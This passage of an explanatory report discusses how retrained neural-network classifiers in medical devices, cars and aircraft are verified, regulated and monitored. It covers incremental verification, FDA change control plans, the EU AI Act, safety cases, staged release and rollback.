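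How much work this saves depends on the update. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that many results carry over after a small change to the weights, but a large change can make reuse slower than starting again. In *MUC-G4* (2025), old proofs carried over well after rounding the weights to save memory, but less well after deleting some of them. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses proofs between different questions about one unchanged network, so it doesn't help with retraining.

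General-purpose verifiers can now handle fairly large networks, but usually only for narrow questions. A typical question is whether any change to a single image's pixels, within a small limit, could alter the network's answer. Eight teams worked on 25 sets of problems at the 2025 annual competition for these programs, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 problems included VGG-16, an image network with about 138 million weights, and a vision transformer. Many of the 2026 problems came in a new file format that can describe several networks in one question, which should make it easier to compare old and new versions with standard tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network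 verification an open problem.

Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so an input very close to a decision boundary can be classified differently on different software or hardware. Developers can reduce this risk by requiring the correct class to lead by at least a small margin.

### Nobody has a formula for a pedestrian

A proof needs an exact statement of which inputs it covers and which answers are right, and in some applications engineers can write one. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) used boxes of safe weights for programs that steer across a simulated frozen lake. The lake is a small grid, so the researchers could list every square from which a move might lead into a hole, and every move that avoids one. The guarantee therefore covered all the dangerous situations and needed no statistical margin. Programs updated with elastic weight consolidation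 instead sometimes stopped avoiding the holes.

Nobody can list every image of a pedestrian, and no formula separates pedestrians from statues, reflections and people on posters. Verifiers instead use regions they can define, such as all images within a small pixel distance of a labelled photograph. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) shows that proofs for separate regions can be combined, but even a million regions would leave out most pictures of pedestrians. Teuber and colleagues doubt that such regions are always meaningful.

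The statistical guarantees avoid the problem by using labelled examples, but they hold only for the population the examples came from. In Aberdeen, for example, the guarantee for a certified box of weights would not have covered images made after the mammography machines' software was upgraded.

Defenders of formal methods reply that engineers should verify the software that uses the classifier's output rather than the classifier itself. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that safety requirements for a car refer to objects, distances and time, not pixels. They want the perception system to report an object's class and position, the uncertainty, and the conditions in which the report is reliable. Engineers can then prove properties of the software that uses these reports, and a monitor can hand control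 to a simpler, verified controller when something looks wrong. For example, a rule that brakes for any solid object within stopping distance doesn't depend on whether the classifier calls it a pedestrian.

This is a good reply for failures that the rest of the car can detect. A retrained classifier that becomes unsure about pedestrians might trigger the monitor, and one that labels them as lamp posts would still trigger the brakes. But if the new version stops detecting some pedestrians and no other sensor picks them up, the verified software will treat the road as clear, which is correct given its input. Zheng and colleagues accept that perception cannot remove all of its own uncertainty. A proof about the whole car therefore has to assume a limit on how often perception misses a person, and that limit has to come from labelled cases for each new version.

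## What do regulators and safety standards require when a classifier is retrained?

To sell a retrained classifier, a company usually has to submit the new version for review or show that the change follows a plan the regulator approved in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published detailed recommendations for such plans, and the European Union's AI Act allows something similar. Standards for cars and aircraft mostly require developers to work out which earlier safety evidence a change has undermined.

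### Freeze, review or plan

According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after release, the FDA had authorised over 1,500 machine-learning devices by June 2026, and manufacturers generally lock them after authorisation. The original test results still apply to a locked model, but only while its inputs stay the same. In Aberdeen, the inputs changed, and an unmodified cancer detector began to flag about three times as many women.

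When a regulator reviews each change to a device, the company can still repair it, but slowly. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. If the device changes, the company generally has to make another submission to the FDA.

When a company submits a plan for updates, the regulator reviews the method for making and testing them before any exist. The company can then release each update without waiting for another review, but the regulator doesn't see the test results first.

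### The FDA's change control plans

The FDA calls this a predetermined change control plan. Its advice is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe the same structure in the August edition. A plan has three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the company intends to make, such as retraining on new data to raise sensitivity or accepting images from another make of scanner.
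2. The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks fixed in advance.
3. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination.

The protocol should name the parts of the model that retraining may change and the events that trigger retraining, such as collecting a certain amount of new data. The company has to keep its test data away from the developers. If it plans to reuse test cases, the FDA asks what will stop developers from learning too much about them, but the guidance sets no limit on reuse.

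The FDA also wants each new version compared with both the original device and the last modified version. Comparing it with the original limits bio-creep, the build-up of small permitted losses from one version to the next, but a new version could pass that comparison and still lose improvements made since the original.

When a version fails its tests, the company should record the failure and not release the change. It may test again if an investigation shows that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. Retesting is sensible if, for example, a file was corrupted, but each extra attempt gives a harmful update another chance to pass by luck. An update with a 5% chance of passing one test has nearly a 10% chance of passing at least one of two on fresh cases.

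The guidance does not call for a count of negative flips. The closest item is an example question about whether the company will rerun earlier patients' data on the new version and tell people if the results differ in a way that matters clinically. It is one of dozens of examples, and not all of them apply to every device.

### When a company still needs a new review

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors heart rhythm, blood pressure and other signals in intensive care and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the company to retrain the software to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. A version that meets both conditions can go straight to hospitals.

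In a second scenario, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. To advertise this, the company needs a new submission, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

A planned change can also need a new review if the company departs from the protocol. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to establish the right answers by a different method from the one in the protocol. The FDA would require a new submission. Releasing a product that deviates from its plan generally breaks the law, and the agency can seize the product or seek an injunction.

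Another rule limits drift from one product to the next. Many devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the company must show equivalence to the version from before those changes, unless the updated version has since passed its own review.

### A real update made under a plan

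Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from CT scans. Its second version adds a network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The first version still handles patients who are missing those details. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, ran both versions on the 300 patients the company had used to validate the first. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%.

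The versions disagreed on ten patients. The published percentages imply that the new version corrected eight errors and made two new ones, apparently one missed case of fibrosis and one false alarm. The paper reports a McNemar p-value of 1.00, but this seems to compare how many patients each version flagged, which was 63 for both, rather than how many each got right. If the versions were equally likely to be right when they disagreed, a difference in accuracy at least as uneven as eight to two would occur 11% of the time.

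The plan's non-inferiority margin was ten percentage points. The update missed three fewer cases, and the 95% interval for the change in sensitivity ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points. If the update had missed three more cases instead, the interval would have been about −9.1 to +1.2 points, and the update would still have passed this comparison. It would also have had to meet the original device's requirements, which included a sensitivity above 30%.

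Reusing the original patients allowed a paired comparison and saved the cost of a new clinical study. But the cases date from 2005 to 2018, so the result is weaker evidence about patients and scanners in 2026. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer.

### How many devices have a plan?

Very few do. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a plan. In *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, Eglovitch (2026) reports what the public could learn about those plans:

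| Element of the plan | Share of plans with public information about it |
| --- | --- |
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| How the company will notify users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |

*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 devices with predetermined change control plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. Their public summaries averaged 5 out of 8 for completeness. None described continuous performance monitoring or how much drift would trigger retraining. The plans themselves may cover both, since companies can keep commercial details confidential, but a hospital deciding whether to accept an update can't check whether they do.

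The reason for the low uptake is unclear. FDA staff stressed in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that plans are optional, and a company that doesn't expect to retrain its model has no use for one. Writing a plan also requires predicting which changes will be worth making.

### The European Union

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in the first assessment and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial.

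The Act has its own version of the change control plan, but with much less detail. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define the permitted changes. "Substantial modification" also has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical device rules, which apply to the same products. A company could therefore have to assess the same retraining run under two different tests.

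The Act also requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. The earlier example of a hospital that only biopsies growths its detector reports, then trains the next version on the results, is one such loop. But a company that sells a locked model and retrains it once a year might argue that its product does not "continue to learn", even though its training labels would have the same fault.

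Under the Act's original timetable, these rules apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. As of December 2026, the rules do not yet apply to medical devices under either timetable.

*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes a proposal to add predetermined change control plans to Europe's medical device rules. At present, an update may require a new assessment, and the cost often leads manufacturers to sell a static model instead. The reform would help only with changes that a company can foresee when it applies, which is often difficult for new kinds of AI.

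### Cars and aircraft

United Nations Regulation 156, which the EU, Japan and others apply to new vehicles, requires manufacturers to have an audited process for software updates. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must determine whether it affects anything covered by the vehicle's official approval. If it does, the approval may need extending. The vehicle must also be able to restore the previous software or enter a safe state if an installation fails. This requirement does not apply when a new pedestrian detector installs correctly but misses more pedestrians than the old one.

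ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, requires an impact analysis of each change. In ordinary software, engineers can often trace an altered line of code to the functions that use it. Retraining a neural network may change every weight, so the analysis can't rule out an effect on any of its outputs. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, specifically covers AI in road vehicles.

Aviation is stricter. Guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has so far covered models that developers train before approval and then freeze, not ones that learn in flight. European rules class a change to an aircraft's design as major if it appreciably affects airworthiness, and as minor otherwise. New weights would be hard to class as a minor change if pilots rely on the classifier to see a runway. The developers would then have to redo much of the learning assurance, which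 is the work of showing that training produced a component that meets its requirements.

### What one retraining run does to a safety case

Standards for autonomous vehicles often require a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Lee and colleagues divide a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. For example, a claim might be that a detector finds 95% of stop signs. The evidence would be a test result, and the argument would be the reasons to think the test images represent the roads where the car will drive.

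Suppose the developers of the stop-sign detector from earlier fine-tune it on new photographs of damaged signs. The following table shows which claims survive.

| Claim | After retraining |
| --- | --- |
| Finding a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres is enough for the car to stop | Stands if the brakes, camera and roads are the same |
| The training images have correct labels and suit British roads | Stands for the old images, but the new ones need checking |
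| Nobody used the verification images in development | Needs checking, because developers may have trained on past failures |
| The detector meets the 95% requirement and the limit on false detections | Needs new tests |
| It works in fog, glare and low light | Needs new tests in each condition |
| Its misses are spread out, so it won't miss one sign in every frame | Needs new tests on whole approaches to a sign |
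| The car's computer runs the network fast enough | Stands if the network's design is the same |
| A monitor takes over when the detector is unsure | Needs new tests, because confidence scores may have shifted |

Most claims about hazards and requirements still hold after retraining, but most claims about the detector's behaviour need new evidence. The main claim, that the car stops at stop signs, depends on both kinds, so it lacks support until the new tests are complete.

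Engineers can do this quickly only if they have recorded which evidence supports which claim, and which model version produced it. Zheng and colleagues recommend that the specifications connecting a perception model to the rest of a vehicle also have version numbers, and that engineers revise them along with the model, its training data and its operating conditions.

None of this works if the developers don't know that the model has changed. Lee and colleagues warn that many AI applications depend on models run by other companies, which may update them without notice. Such an update can suddenly invalidate the evidence in an application's safety case.

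### Updating confidence during operation

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, links claims in the safety case to safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim linked to it is in doubt. Some indicators, such as accident counts, change only after harm has occurred, but others, such as the number of low-confidence classifications, give earlier warning.

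Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, turn these indicators into a running measure of confidence. For r successes and s failures, they calculate

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

They tried this on a traffic cone detector that had found 2,334 cones and missed 106 in testing. For the claim that the detector performs well enough, these counts give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then increased the uncertainty to allow for doubts about the test data.

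During a simulated drive, a monitor checks ten frames at a time and counts a frame as a failure if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. Ten frames without a failure give a belief of 10/12, or 0.83, in the indicator. The method combines this with the existing confidence in the claim, so belief in the claim rises slowly. After a failure, the method also moves some belief directly to disbelief, so confidence drops at once and recovers slowly.

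Herd, Heinemann and colleagues chose this penalty to be cautious, and the result is not an ordinary probability that the claim is true. The result also depends heavily on the threshold. If every frame contains three cones and the detector always misses one, no frame counts as a failure, and confidence in the detector rises. The simulation supplied the true position of every cone, but on a real road a monitor would need another sensor or later labelling to notice a missed one.

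Retraining raises a further problem, because the record of clean frames was built up with the old weights. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest using a lasting fall in confidence to trigger retraining, but they don't work out how much of that record should count for the new version. The safest choice is to count none of it, and a developer who wants to keep some would need to show that the two versions give the same answers in the situations the record covers.

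### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

Even careful testing before release can miss problems, so developers often give an update to a few hospitals or vehicles first. This staged release shows how people respond to the new version's answers, unlike silent parallel running, where nobody acts on them. It also limits how many people a bad version can harm.

| Measure | What it can catch | How late |
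| --- | --- | --- |
| Staged release | Crashes, floods of false alarms, users who misread the new output | Hours to weeks |
| Tracking the share of inputs the system reports | Large shifts in scores, from new weights or new equipment | Days |
| Expert review of a random sample | Errors that an expert can see in the image | Weeks |
| Following what happens to people | Missed targets | Months to years |
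| Incident reports | Harm that somebody notices and blames on the system | Unpredictable, sometimes never |

A rise in false alarms can be detected much sooner than a rise in missed targets. Suppose a screening programme gives half its sites a new cancer detector. The programme needs about 8,200 examinations on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6% in the share of women flagged. It needs about 680 cancers on each version to have the same chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%. At the rate Norwegian screening finds cancers, that takes about 109,000 examinations per version, plus time for missed cancers to appear.

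According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in a classifier's performance, because such a decline is not a reportable event.

Microsoft took about six days to roll its email filter back to the previous version after the filter began rejecting ordinary Gmail messages. The FDA asks companies whether they will have criteria for rolling back, but leaves the criteria to them. A useful plan would name the measurement, the limit that would prompt a rollback and the person who decides, and would keep the old version ready to run.

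Restoring the old version doesn't correct the decisions made with the new one. If a hospital discovers after three months that an update misses some tumours, it also has to run the old version on the examinations that the update cleared, which it can do only if it has kept the images. Rolling back also doesn't fix the problem when the images themselves have changed, as they had in Aberdeen.

### Who should check the update?

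In October 2025 the radiology company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt certain detection and triage software from review before sale if the manufacturer already had clearance for a similar product. The company offered safeguards in place of the review, including monitoring after release. In its statement *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, it blames regulation for the low use of AI in the United States, where AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks and there may be a shortage of 42,000 radiologists by 2033.

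The RSNA, a society of radiologists, objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small modifications. It added that developers train most imaging models on retrospective data and that prospective trials are still rare. The FDA refused the request in April 2026. According to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review, the agency's reasons included variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after release. The screening figures above support the concern about monitoring, which would take far too long to reveal a moderate loss of sensitivity.

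Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA suggested companies use change control plans to achieve some of the exemption's aims. Dabek and colleagues also see these plans as a way to improve devices faster, and say their low use may be a missed opportunity.

The main objection to plans is that they rely on the manufacturer's own tests. The company gathers the cases, runs the comparison and decides whether the update has passed. If it misjudges a result, the FDA may not find out until patients have used the new version. A plan can also set a generous margin for lost performance that stays in place for years, and Fibresolve's would have allowed a noticeable drop.

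Manufacturers supply most of the test results in an ordinary review too, but a plan removes the FDA's chance to question those results before release. In exchange, the company must commit to its pass marks before it knows how the new version performs, which makes it harder to choose a convenient margin afterwards. An independent body could hold the test cases and run both versions on them, which would answer much of the objection without bringing back a full review. Publishing the number of lost and gained answers after each update would also help, and would take very little effort.

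It is still unknown whether plans speed up improvement. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say changes that could once take years now reach patients far sooner, but they don't compare release times with and without a plan.
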